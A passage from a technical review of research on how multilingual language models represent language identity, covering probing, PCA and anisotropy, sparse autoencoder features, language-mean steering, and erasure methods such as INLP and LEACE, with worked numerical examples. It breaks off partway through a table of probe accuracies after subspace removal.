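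The depth at which a language is most prominent is harder to determine. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* compared the probe's direction for each language with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. It assigned each token to the closest language direction, then found the layer at which each language received the largest share of tokens. For German, this was the last layer in three models, the first in one, and somewhere in the first fifth of the network in the other two, so the results don't support any particular depth.

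The study also checked whether the tokens nearest to a language's direction belonged to that language. In models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, 16.4% of the tokens nearest to the Chinese direction were Chinese, compared with 3.9% in mainly English models. The figure for German was below 1% in every model. The paper concludes that the directions reflect something deeper than script. But it identified German tokens by their accented characters, which presumably excluded ordinary German words such as "Katze", so the low German figure may be due more to this rule than to the direction.

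### Why the largest components can miss language

Language identity can be readable at layer 1 without dominating the variance there. The clearest evidence comes from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which found that in some middle layers a probe can identify the language from the principal components that hold the last 2% of the variance, but not from those that hold the other 98%. The study used 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, in each of the ten languages.

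The pattern appeared in layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B (30 layers), in 19 to 23 consecutive layers of each Qwen3 model, and in layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B (36 layers). SmolLM3-3B is a counterexample to the idea that language dominates the variance early, because its largest components carried almost no information about language from the first layer on.

The earlier example shows how this can happen if we add a second unrelated axis. With only one, the second component would be language, and the published procedure always keeps at least two components. Suppose the variance of both unrelated axes grows towards the middle of the network and shrinks again near the end, while language and content stay the same throughout.

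| Depth | Language | Content | Unrelated axes | Language's share of variance | Components kept at 98% | Is language among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 4 | 1 and 0.5 | 64.5% | 4 | Yes |
| Middle | 10 | 4 | 1,000 and 500 | 0.7% | 2 | No |
| Late | 10 | 4 | 20 and 10 | 22.7% | 4 | Yes |

The English and German means are the same distance apart at all three depths, so a probe on the language axis works equally well at each. Language is the first principal component in the early layer, the third in the middle layer (where the 98% cutoff discards it), and the third or tied for second in the late layer.

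Variance can be just as concentrated in real models. At the layer where each affected model appeared to mix its languages most, two components held 98% of the variance, although the activations had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. The probes show that these two components carry hardly any language information, but they don't show what information the components do carry. Token position is one candidate, given the spirals found in an earlier multilingual model, but this would need to be checked in BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3.

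The paper describes language identity as "relocated" to the smaller components, but in the example the language axis stays fixed while the variance on other axes grows. In real networks the axis might move or stay fixed, and probes trained separately at each layer can't distinguish the two. One could instead test an early-layer probe on middle-layer activations, or compare how much of the difference between translations a language subspace captures at different depths.

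### A narrow cone is not enough

The "anisotropy" in the paper's title means that activations do not spread evenly in all directions. The term covers two patterns that are easy to confuse. Activations may all point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, or they may vary around their average mainly along a few directions. Only the second pattern makes PCA miss language.

Suppose the English activations are all (100, −3) and the German ones (100, 3). The cosine between them is 0.998, so they form a very narrow cone. But centring subtracts the average, (100, 0), and the remaining activations differ only in the second coordinate, which encodes language.

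The models show the same pattern. The table below gives the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations and the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Average cosine | Components for 98% | Do the main components lose language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | Yes |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | Yes |
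| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | Yes |
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | Partly |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | No |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | No |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have equally narrow cones, but OPT-6.7B needs more than a thousand times as many components to reach the 98% cutoff. The cutoff therefore keeps most of OPT-6.7B's dimensions, including the ones that carry language. This doesn't mean language is dominant in OPT or XGLM, since a property could rank 1,000th out of 2,048 in XGLM-4.5B and still be kept.

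The probe on the remaining components did badly in both OPT and XGLM, which suggests that they hold little language information. But the study used regression that penalises large weights, and it did not rescale the components. A probe needs a large weight to use a direction along which activations barely vary, so the penalty may have kept it from detecting some language information.

Training can change how concentrated the variance is, so two versions of the same network can give very different PCA plots. BLOOM-560M, the smallest BLOOM model, needed 20 components at its most mixed layer, and the probe on its main components was never less than 77% accurate. After further training to follow instructions, it needed only two components.

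Relying on the large components can also make missing language information look like a shared representation. One method keeps 98% of the variance, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language, and measures the percentage of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high percentage supposedly means that the languages share a representation. Qwen3-8B's score peaked at 90%. But the score would also be about 90% if the retained components carried no information about language, because a token's own language would then fit best only about one time in ten, by chance.

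### Languages that seem to merge

The same problem affects plots of how languages separate or overlap from layer to layer. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) applied PCA to each of Gemma 12B's 48 layers. The languages overlapped most between layers 16 and 32, and the authors used this to choose where to edit the activations. The plots are a reasonable basis for that choice, but a weaker one for concluding that those layers no longer encode the language. In Qwen3-8B, a plot of the first two components at the most mixed layer would show the plane in which a probe can't find the language.

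There is evidence that translations become more alike in the middle of a network. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, compared activations at the last position of questions in English and four other languages. For English and Chinese versions of logic problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity was 0.58 at the start, rose to 0.85 in the 13th of 32 layers, and fell to 0.36 at the end. Different questions in the same language became less similar in the middle and more similar again near the output. Shao and colleagues report that plots made with PCA and two other methods are consistent with these results.

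One interpretation is that the middle layers work on the meaning of the question and the last ones prepare to answer in a particular language. This fits the cosines, but it doesn't require language information to disappear. For two vectors of equal length *s*, the length of their difference is

```
s × √(2 − 2 × cosine)
```

At a cosine of 0.85, the difference between a question and its translation is about 0.55 times as long as either activation. That difference is easily large enough to include a direction that identifies the language, and the probes indicate that such directions exist. The curve is also least informative about the hypothesis in the first few layers. Its starting values varied between settings, which Shao and colleagues attribute to differences in how the tokenizer splits the text.

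Whether languages stay separate near the output depends on the training objective. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* plotted 1,000 English–Japanese translation pairs using activations from mGTE, a 12-layer model that turns sentences into vectors for searching by meaning. The activations were averaged over the tokens of each sentence. The two languages were completely separate at layers 1 and 4, less so at layer 8, and fully mixed at layer 12. In the model that mGTE was made from, which had not yet been trained for sentence similarity, they were separate at all four layers.

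The difference makes sense because a model that predicts missing words needs language information near the output to produce them in the right language. A model for matching translations does better if an English sentence and its Japanese version end up close together. However, these plots used t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours close. A plot in which the languages mix therefore shows that translations have become neighbours, but a linear probe might still tell the languages apart.

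### When language does come first

The same paper's plot of English and Japanese words, mentioned earlier, is the best example here of language dominating the variance. The researchers computed its "static word embeddings" by averaging each word's activation at the last layer of mGTE, rather than layer 0, over 100 sentences. They then represented sentences as averages of these word vectors and applied PCA to 100,000 sentences from each language. The first two components separated English from Chinese and German as clearly as from Japanese.

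These components were large enough to interfere with using the vectors to find a sentence's translation, because they grouped sentences by language instead of meaning. F1 scores such a search by combining the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Discarding the leading 1% of components, which is seven directions, raised the average F1 score from 33.2 to 74.6 for English–Japanese and from 49.6 to 93.8 for English–German.

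Averaging may explain why words from the last layer separate by language when whole sentences at that layer do not. A word's vector is an average over 100 contexts, so much of the variation due to content cancels out, while anything that depends on the language remains. In the covariance matrix, *W* shrinks and *B* does not. If so, averaging helped to make language the largest component, and the plot is not evidence that language dominates individual activations at that depth. Either way, the plot is not evidence about early layers.

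### Features that appear late

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found most language-specific features in the middle and late layers, which is surprising if language is readable after one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Andrylie and colleagues searched the dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, which held about two million features across all layers, for features specific to one of 15 languages.

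To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the example texts. It also had to be active less than half as often in every other language. For example, a feature active on 40% of German tokens could qualify if it were active on 5% of English tokens, but not if it were active on 25%. Only 540 features qualified. Features shared by two to eight languages also appeared mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

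This is consistent with the probing results because the autoencoders reconstructed what each layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. In the toy example, attention writes the language difference into the stream once, in the first layer. A probe could read it from the stream at every later layer, but we wouldn't expect an autoencoder trained on feed-forward outputs to find it at any of them.

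The number of language-specific features in a layer does not measure how much information about language it contains, because a single feature active only in German would be enough to identify German. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one English feature responds largely to conversational text and another to the numbers, dates and names common in formal writing. Both count as specific to English, though they appear to divide English by style. A late layer could contain many such features because the model's output needs words, endings and punctuation in the right language. Consistent with this, features from deeper layers tended to favour output tokens from a particular language, while those from shallower layers tended to favour more generic tokens.

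The counts therefore show where feed-forward parts write language-specific features, but not where other parts of the network first read the language. Features specific to German might be concentrated in late layers and still depend on a language direction from layer 1. Only editing the activations can show whether they do, and the results depend on which layers are edited. Han and colleagues found that editing middle layers worked best for sharing facts between languages, while editing deeper layers worked best for answers that depend on local culture.

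## How many directions language takes up and what they encode

A probe can identify the language from a layer's activations, but it can't show how many directions carry that information or whether they encode the language itself or something that goes with it, such as the alphabet. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* investigated both questions in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens in 100 languages. XLM-R has only 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, but the study covered 88 languages, far more than most later work.

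### A slice of activation space for each language

For each language, the researchers collected about 262,000 activations at a layer, subtracted the language mean, and kept enough principal components to reach a fixed share of the variance (thresholds from 75% to 99% gave similar results). These components define an affine subspace that passes through the language mean. It differs from a language-identity subspace because it captures how texts within one language differ from one another. The median of 335 dimensions therefore covers everything XLM-R represents within a language and is not the dimensionality of language identity.

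To test whether a slice holds what the model needs, the researchers projected activations onto it:

```
P_A(h) = V_A V_Aᵀ (h − m_A) + m_A
```

The columns of V_A are the directions kept for language A, and m_A is its mean. The projection keeps the variation along those directions and replaces everything outside them with the language's mean. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, rose only slightly even though the projection removed more than half the dimensions. Projecting onto another language's subspace raised it far more.

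Much of that harm came from the position of language B's subspace rather than its orientation. When the researchers shifted it to pass through language A's mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with A's own subspace.

A second comparison ignores the means and measures the distance between two languages' covariance matrices, K_A and K_B:

```
distance = √( Σ (log λᵢ)² )
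```

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B, which all equal 1 if the matrices are the same. To make the distances easier to interpret, the researchers calculated how much they would have to rotate or stretch a language's subspace to produce the same distance. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance matched a rotation of less than five degrees, or a stretch of less than 1.6 times. The distance between Spanish and Chinese at layer 8 matched a rotation of two degrees, or stretching or shrinking every axis by a factor of 1.53, which changes each variance by a factor of 2.3. The subspaces are therefore similar but not interchangeable, and the sample may overstate their similarity, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European.

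If slices roughly match once the means are subtracted, a language mostly shifts activations by a constant amount. The language-mean method assumes exactly this.

### Shifting activations from one language to another

Adding m_B − m_A to the activations for a text in language A should therefore make XLM-R predict tokens from language B. The researchers tried this for every pair of languages, editing one layer at a time. They counted a token as part of a language's vocabulary if it made up at least one in a million tokens of that language's web text, and they excluded 945 tokens that nearly all the languages use, mostly digits, punctuation and short strings of letters. Because the vocabularies overlap, 10% of the predictions were in the target language's vocabulary even without an edit.

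The shift alone substantially raised the share of predictions in language B's vocabulary. Shifting and then projecting onto B's subspace raised it to 47%, while the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. Random predictions would fall in any given language's vocabulary 5.4% of the time. The test is lenient because it checks only that a token belongs to the right vocabulary, so a model that filled every gap in a German text with "der" would get a perfect score.

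Shifting activations from language A's mean to language B's and then projecting them onto B's subspace brought out more B tokens than the shift alone, which bears on how many dimensions language takes up. The shift moves activations along a single direction for each pair of languages, and 88 language means can span at most 87 dimensions. The projection leaves the shifted mean in place and removes A's variation outside B's subspace, which typically has more than 400 dimensions. Some of what marks an activation as belonging to A must therefore lie in how A's activations vary around their mean, which the language-mean method would miss.

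### Axes for language, position and part of speech

The study also used linear discriminant analysis to find the axes that best separate the 88 languages. On the first two axes, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers and more by script in the earlier layers and the last one. The clustering by script makes sense because those layers are closest to the input or output tokens.

The axes computed at layer 8 were also stable across layers, giving nearly identical plots for layers 5 to 9 and similar ones for layers 3 to 11. In XLM-R, the language axis mostly keeps the same direction, though a different direction may separate languages in layers 1 and 2, which fall outside this range. For BLOOM and Qwen3, it was unclear whether the axis changes direction between layers or stays fixed while the variance on other axes grows.

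For contrast, the researchers looked for axes that encode the same thing in every language. Using axes fitted to token position, they could tell where a token was in the text without knowing the language. This is unsurprising because XLM-R adds the same position vectors to its input in every language. Part of speech is a harder test because the model never receives labels for nouns and verbs. One set of axes still separated nouns, verbs and adjectives across languages, and it gave similar plots from layer 1 to layer 10.

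These shared axes were often at right angles to the ones that separate languages, which would let a model change the language part of an activation without disturbing the rest. That would fit the hypothesis, but the study warns against reading much into it, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value.

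### Counting the dimensions

Bafna and colleagues used translation pairs to try to count the dimensions that language takes up. They scaled each activation to length 1, took the differences between all pairs of translations and centred them. They measured effective dimensionality with the participation ratio described earlier, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares.

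Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer encoders from scratch on up to 100 languages. In the one training setup they examined, the share of the model's dimensions taken up by differences between languages grew as they added languages and reached 50%. By contrast, they proved that 30 extra dimensions could be enough for 7,000 languages.

I would not conclude from this that language identity fills half the space, because the formula gives small directions a lot of weight. Researchers more often apply the participation ratio to variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose one singular value is 10 and a hundred others are 1, so that a single direction holds half the variance. The formula used here gives an effective dimensionality of 60.5, while the version with squares gives 4.0.

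Differences between translations reflect both language identity and effects specific to each item, and these effects can fill far more than the 99 dimensions available to 100 language means. The 50% figure therefore covers all the ways a small model's translations differ. Punglia and colleagues took a more direct approach, removing more and more directions and testing when the language could no longer be read.

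### Do language and content share directions?

Bafna and colleagues also built a concept subspace from the differences between texts with different content in the same language. They kept enough leading directions of each subspace to account for 20% of its variation, and compared the two subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on.

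```
overlap = (average of cos²θᵢ − b) / (1 − b)
b = max(d_c, d_l) / D
```

Here d_c and d_l are the numbers of concept and language directions, D is the dimension of the whole space, and b is the average cos²θ expected by chance. For example, if 10 concept directions and 5 language directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average cos²θ of 0.55, then b is 0.1 and the overlap is 0.5. An overlap of 0 is chance level, and 1 means the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one.

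The overlap was generally high, whatever the training setup or the number of languages. This seems to conflict with the near-right angles in XLM-R, but the two methods measure different things. Discriminant analysis divides by the variance within each language, so it gives less weight to directions along which content varies a lot. Translation differences are not adjusted in this way. If a model represents a sentence and its translation as meaning slightly different things, their difference is partly content, and the overlap rises even if language has directions of its own. Measuring the overlap with language means instead of translation differences would help settle this, because averaging over many texts cancels most of the content. Bafna and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, which seems right.

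### Contrasts between related languages

If each language had an independent direction, one could adjust German without affecting Dutch. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds for four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They studied all 28 pairs in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

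They worked mainly with output vectors, the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. For each pair of languages, they took translations in which both words were single tokens, subtracted one word's output vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. They compared the resulting directions with an adjusted inner product:

```
⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v
```

The inner product is adjusted using Σ, the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, so that directions along which all words vary widely don't dominate. In this framework, two properties are "causally separable" if changing one doesn't change the other, and the directions for such properties should be at right angles under this inner product.

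Most pairs of languages had a consistent direction. When the researchers left a word pair out of the average, the difference between its two words still tended to point along the direction computed from the rest, while differences between random words averaged near zero. The effect was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions for language pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly at right angles to each other.

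The near-right angles between contrasts that share no language don't require 28 separate directions, because eight evenly spaced languages would also produce them. Suppose each language has one vector of length 1 and every two languages are equally far apart. French minus Spanish is then exactly at right angles to German minus English, while French minus Spanish and French minus German have a cosine of 0.5. All 28 contrasts between the eight languages fit into seven dimensions.

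The pattern fails when some languages are related. Suppose the vectors for two languages have an inner product of 0.3 if the languages are from the same family and 0 if they are not. Then Spanish minus German and Portuguese minus English have a cosine of 0.3, because both point from a Germanic language to a Romance one. Moving an activation along one of these directions also moves it partly along the other.

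Marinov and colleagues report overlaps that follow relatedness in this way, but they judge this from a heat map and give no statistic for the match. They also tested directions on running text in Qwen3-4B. French and Spanish Wikipedia passages separated along the Italian-to-Portuguese direction, although neither French nor Spanish is part of that contrast, but overlapped along the German-to-English direction. Contrasts involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, which fits the German rule of capitalising nouns.

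The paper also says that the languages of each family form a simplex, which for four languages is a tetrahedron. I think this is its weakest claim, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The distances between the corners are more informative, because more closely related languages tended to be nearer each other.

### Script, vocabulary, family or grammar

Shared spelling might explain why the related languages overlap, since Spanish and Portuguese have many words that look alike. Script can't, because all eight languages use the Latin alphabet. The same reasoning applies to Llama 3.2 1B, in which *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* found the Spanish and Portuguese clusters much closer to each other than to the French one.

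Script, token frequencies, family and grammar usually change together from one language to the next. Separating them takes comparisons that hold some of these fixed:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | Words, meaning, grammar | Script, tokens |
| Hindi and Urdu | Most grammar, many everyday words | Script, tokens, formal vocabulary |
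| Basque and Spanish | Script, region | Family, grammar, most words |
| A text and the same words in random order | Script, words and their frequencies | Word order |

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computed a vector for each of 19 languages from parallel text at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then grouped the languages by cosine distance. Hindi and Urdu were among the closest pairs, at 0.024, even though they use different scripts, which suggests that script is not decisive. Basque grouped with Turkish, at a much larger distance of 0.136. The two languages are unrelated, and Spanish uses the same alphabet as both, so neither family nor script explains the grouping. It may reflect grammar, since both languages build long words out of suffixes, or tokenization, since tokenizers tend to cut such words into many pieces.

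Script does matter in other cases. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) also found that Hindi and Urdu cluster together, but that Slavic languages written in Cyrillic form a separate cluster from those written in Latin letters. In Llama 3.1, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found 781 neurons specific to Hindi, about twice as many as for Swedish. Roughly three-quarters of the Swedish neurons were shared with Danish, which has nearly the same alphabet, vocabulary and grammar, so any of these similarities could explain the overlap.

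Serbian is the cleanest test case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one script to the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 sets of sentences through five Gemma models and used sparse autoencoders to find the features active at the final token. Similarity was the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for either. The same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, slightly higher than a sentence and its paraphrase in one script (0.54).

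That result is mostly about meaning. For language identity, the useful figures come from unrelated sentences, which have no content in common:

| Unrelated sentences | Smallest model (270M) | Largest model (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian, same script | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Serbian, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Serbian in Latin letters, and English | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters, and English | 0.25 | 0.16 |

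Changing the script reduces overlap slightly in the smallest model and not at all in the largest, while changing the language reduces it more in both. Sharing an alphabet with English makes almost no difference. With only 30 sets of sentences, the small gaps are uncertain, but this is the pattern we would expect if the models represent Serbian as a language and not just as an alphabet.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for neurons and autoencoder features active mainly for one language, then repeated the search after automatically converting the text to Latin letters. The two sets of units typically overlapped by less than 0.3 on the same measure. Romanised text also shared almost no such units with English, so romanised Hindi resembled neither ordinary Hindi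 nor English. Shuffling the words had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. These units seem to respond to which tokens appear rather than to sentence structure.

Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only units selected for being specific to a language, which may be exactly the ones that respond to particular characters. Familiarity could matter too, since models are trained on plenty of Serbian in both scripts but little Hindi in the spelling that conversion software produces. But familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the larger models could translate the romanised text fairly well.

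The results by depth matter most for the hypothesis about early layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons for native and romanised text was lowest near the input and peaked at only about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. XLM-R likewise grouped languages by script in its early layers and by family later. Karne averaged over early, middle and late layers, so the Serbian figures don't show whether the first few layers already represent the two scripts as one language. Until someone tests that, a direction that separates Russian from German at layer 1 could encode script rather than language.

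## Whether removing the subspace removes the language

Every method described so far returns a set of directions, whether or not those directions hold all the information about language. To find out, researchers delete the directions from the activations and test whether a probe can still identify the language. If the columns of *U* are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the edited activation is

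```
h′ = h − U Uᵀ h
```

Removing the subspace is orthogonal projection again, with several directions at once. Xie et al. and Zhao et al. both removed their language subspaces this way. When Zhao et al. plotted the edited activations, other languages had moved towards the English cluster. The effect was clearest in the middle layers, while languages stayed more separate in the upper layers. But the plots show only two dimensions, so information about language might remain in the others.

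### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe is trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones, while a retrained probe is both trained and tested on edited activations. The two can give opposite results for the same edit.

Suppose axis 1 averages 7 for English and 13 for German, axis 2 averages −1 for English and +1 for German, and individual texts lie very close to these averages. A probe adds the two values and labels a text German if the total is above 10. Deleting axis 1 leaves totals of about −1 and +1, so the original probe, left unchanged, labels every text English. A retrained probe with a threshold of 0 labels every text correctly.

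A frozen probe fails when removing the subspace disturbs something the probe relied on, but the language may still be easy to decode. A retrained probe tests the stronger version of the low-dimensional claim, that the subspace contains all the information about language. If the retrained probe succeeds, that version is false for the subspace tested. If it fails, no probe of the same kind can recover the language, although a more flexible one might.

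The frozen probe in the example failed for a slightly silly reason. The edit set axis 1 to 0, far from its usual value of about 10. Setting it to 10 for every text would have removed the same information and left totals of 9 and 11, which the frozen probe classifies correctly. The formula for this version subtracts the overall average first:

```
h′ = h − U Uᵀ (h − h̄)
```

Like a frozen probe, a network's later layers have fixed weights that do not adapt to the edit. The edit could therefore disrupt these layers even if a retrained probe scores 100%.

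### Iterative nullspace projection and multilingual BERT

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used retrained probes to remove language information. Their method, Iterative Nullspace Projection, repeatedly trains a new classifier and projects out its directions, until none does better than always naming the most common language.

One round of training a linear probe and projecting out its direction is rarely enough to remove the language. In the earlier example, English and German average −3 and +3 on axis 1, with a variance of 1. Suppose they also differ on a second axis, with averages of −1 and +1 and a variance of only 0.04. The best linear probe divides the gap on each axis by the variance, so its weights are 6 and 50. Projecting out its direction therefore removes most of the second axis and hardly any of the first. The language averages were 6.3 apart before the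 edit and are still 5.7 apart after it, so a new probe does almost as well as the old one. A second round removes the remaining difference, but the two rounds together delete the whole plane.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on gender associations in word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors reached 85.0% accuracy, which means that much of the information survived in a form a linear classifier could not use.

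*It's not Greek to mBERT* applied the method to language identity in the same year. The study took random tokens from transcripts of talks in 15 languages and ran 20 rounds of the method on multilingual BERT, once for the embeddings and once for the last layer. It then sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were languages. The table gives the V-measure, which ranges from 0% if the clusters are unrelated to the languages to 100% if they match exactly.

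| | All dimensions | Inside the language subspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Last layer | 80.5% | 90.35% | 11.4% |

The embeddings separated the Romance languages poorly and grouped Taiwanese with mainland Chinese text, while the last layer separated the texts within both groups. This fits the view that differences between languages in the early layers are largely differences between tokens.

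Removing the language subspace from both the activations and the output vectors also changed the words that the model predicted. For tokens in English sentences, the share of the ten most likely predictions that were English fell from 78.3% to 41.4%. Many of the new predictions were translations, such as "ocasionalmente" for "sometimes". The predictions' average similarity in meaning to the original word fell only from 0.471 to 0.438, which suggests that removing the subspace did more than add noise.

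These results support the existence of a language subspace but give little support for it being small. With 15 languages and 20 rounds, the method could have removed up to 300 of the model's 768 dimensions. Removing a random subspace of the same size for comparison would help separate the loss of language information from general damage. Clustering is also a weaker test than a retrained probe, because it depends on which vectors are close together and can miss small differences that a probe can use.

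A much smaller edit, along a single direction for each pair of languages, also had some effect. In the study, subtracting the average English embedding from an English word's embedding and adding the average for another language put the correct translation among the ten nearest words 46.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the unedited embedding.

Other work suggests that so many rounds are needed partly because of the method itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single projection that removes the direction between two class averages. The single projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the remaining vectors less. When the classes are two languages, this is the language-mean method. In the example, the difference is (6, 2), and one projection makes the two averages coincide while leaving the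 other dimension of the plane intact.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if at least two classes have different average activations. A linear score averaged over all German texts equals the score of the average German activation, so if all languages have the same average activation, every linear score has the same average in every language. The loss functions normally used to train classifiers are convex, so spreading scores out around their average cannot lower the expected loss, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

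Any projection that removes all the differences between the language means meets this condition. LEACE, the method that the paper introduces, finds the one that changes the activations least:

```
h′ = h − C^½ P C^−½ (h − h̄)
```

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by C^−½ rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled differences between language means, and C^½ undoes the rescaling.

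Suppose English and German differ only on axis 1. Within each language, axis 2 has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with axis 1. Orthogonal projection sets axis 1 to 0 for every text. LEACE sets it to the best linear estimate from axis 2, which is 0.8 times the value on axis 2. A text with a value of 2 on axis 2 therefore gets 1.6 on axis 1. Neither method leaves the language identifiable, but LEACE preserves the relationship between the axes.

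Erasure methods can differ greatly in their side effects. In the LEACE study, removing part-of-speech information from BERT took LEACE 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of Iterative Nullspace Projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable. When the study removed this information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. Most of the damage from the cruder method was therefore avoidable and can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information.

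The guarantee covers expected loss but not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank texts by language when the averages are equal. For example, if three-quarters of English texts have the value −1 along some direction, the other quarter have the value 3, and every German text has the value 0, then both averages are 0. Yet a random German text scores higher than a random English one three-quarters of the time.

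In practice, LEACE equalises the language means only on the texts used to fit it. On other texts, the means may differ along directions it did not remove.

### How much of a translation the subspace captures

Punglia and colleagues ran the fullest set of removal tests on recent language models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B on the two eleven-language collections described earlier, MATH (competition problems) and MGSM (grade-school problems). At each layer, they built subspaces from the activations at the final prompt token.

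Before removing anything, they measured how much of the difference between translations lies inside each subspace. For one problem in languages *s* and *t*, the difference is v = h(i, t) − h(i, s), and its capture is the share of its squared length inside the subspace:

```
capture = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²
```

If *v* is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, capture is 9/25, or 36%. Punglia and colleagues averaged capture over all test problems and all 55 language pairs.

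With ten directions, capture fell towards the middle of each network and rose again near the output. The table gives the percentage captured at each network's low point, which was between 51% and 67% of the way through the network. The researchers fitted the subspaces for the MATH columns on half the problems and measured capture on the other half, and fitted those for the MGSM columns on all of MATH.

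| Model | Language-mean, MATH | Within-item PCA, MATH | Language-mean, MGSM | Within-item PCA, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 47.9 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 60.8 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9 | 49.4 | 24.0 | 29.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 39.5 |

On MGSM, more than half of the translation difference lay outside the subspace at these layers, whichever method built it. In every model, the subspace captured less of the difference on MGSM than on MATH. Punglia and colleagues caution that the fitting sample changed in size along with the texts. But the MGSM test had the larger sample, which should have improved capture, so the drop probably comes from the change of texts.

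In layer 18 of Qwen2.5, ten directions found by within-item PCA captured 47.9% of the difference between MATH translations, while ten random directions captured 0.28%. Adding more PCA directions helped, with diminishing returns. Twenty captured 56.5% and 100 captured 74.0%. Each of the first ten added 4.8 percentage points on average, and each of the last 80 added about 0.2. A random direction adds about 0.03, so even the later PCA directions capture something that recurs across problems.

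A subspace can contain everything needed to identify the language and still have low capture. Suppose German and English differ by exactly 6 on one axis, and the wording of each translation adds differences with a total squared length of 64 on other axes. The language axis then captures 36% of the squared translation difference, since 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36.

High capture does not prove there is a language subspace either. At the MGSM low points, pooled PCA, which uses no language labels, captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, slightly more than the language-mean method in both models. Within-item PCA captured more than pooled PCA in all four models, but much of the change from translation lies along directions in which activations vary widely anyway.

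### What the probes could still read

For the removal test, Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces on MATH and probed MGSM. They trained each probe on 200 problems to distinguish the eleven languages, tested it on the other 50, and repeated this until every problem had been in the test set. The probes made no mistakes when nothing was removed. The next table gives the frozen probe's accuracy, in percent, after ten directions were removed at the layer where capture on MATH was lowest.

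| Model | Layer | Language-mean | Within-item PCA | Pooled PCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
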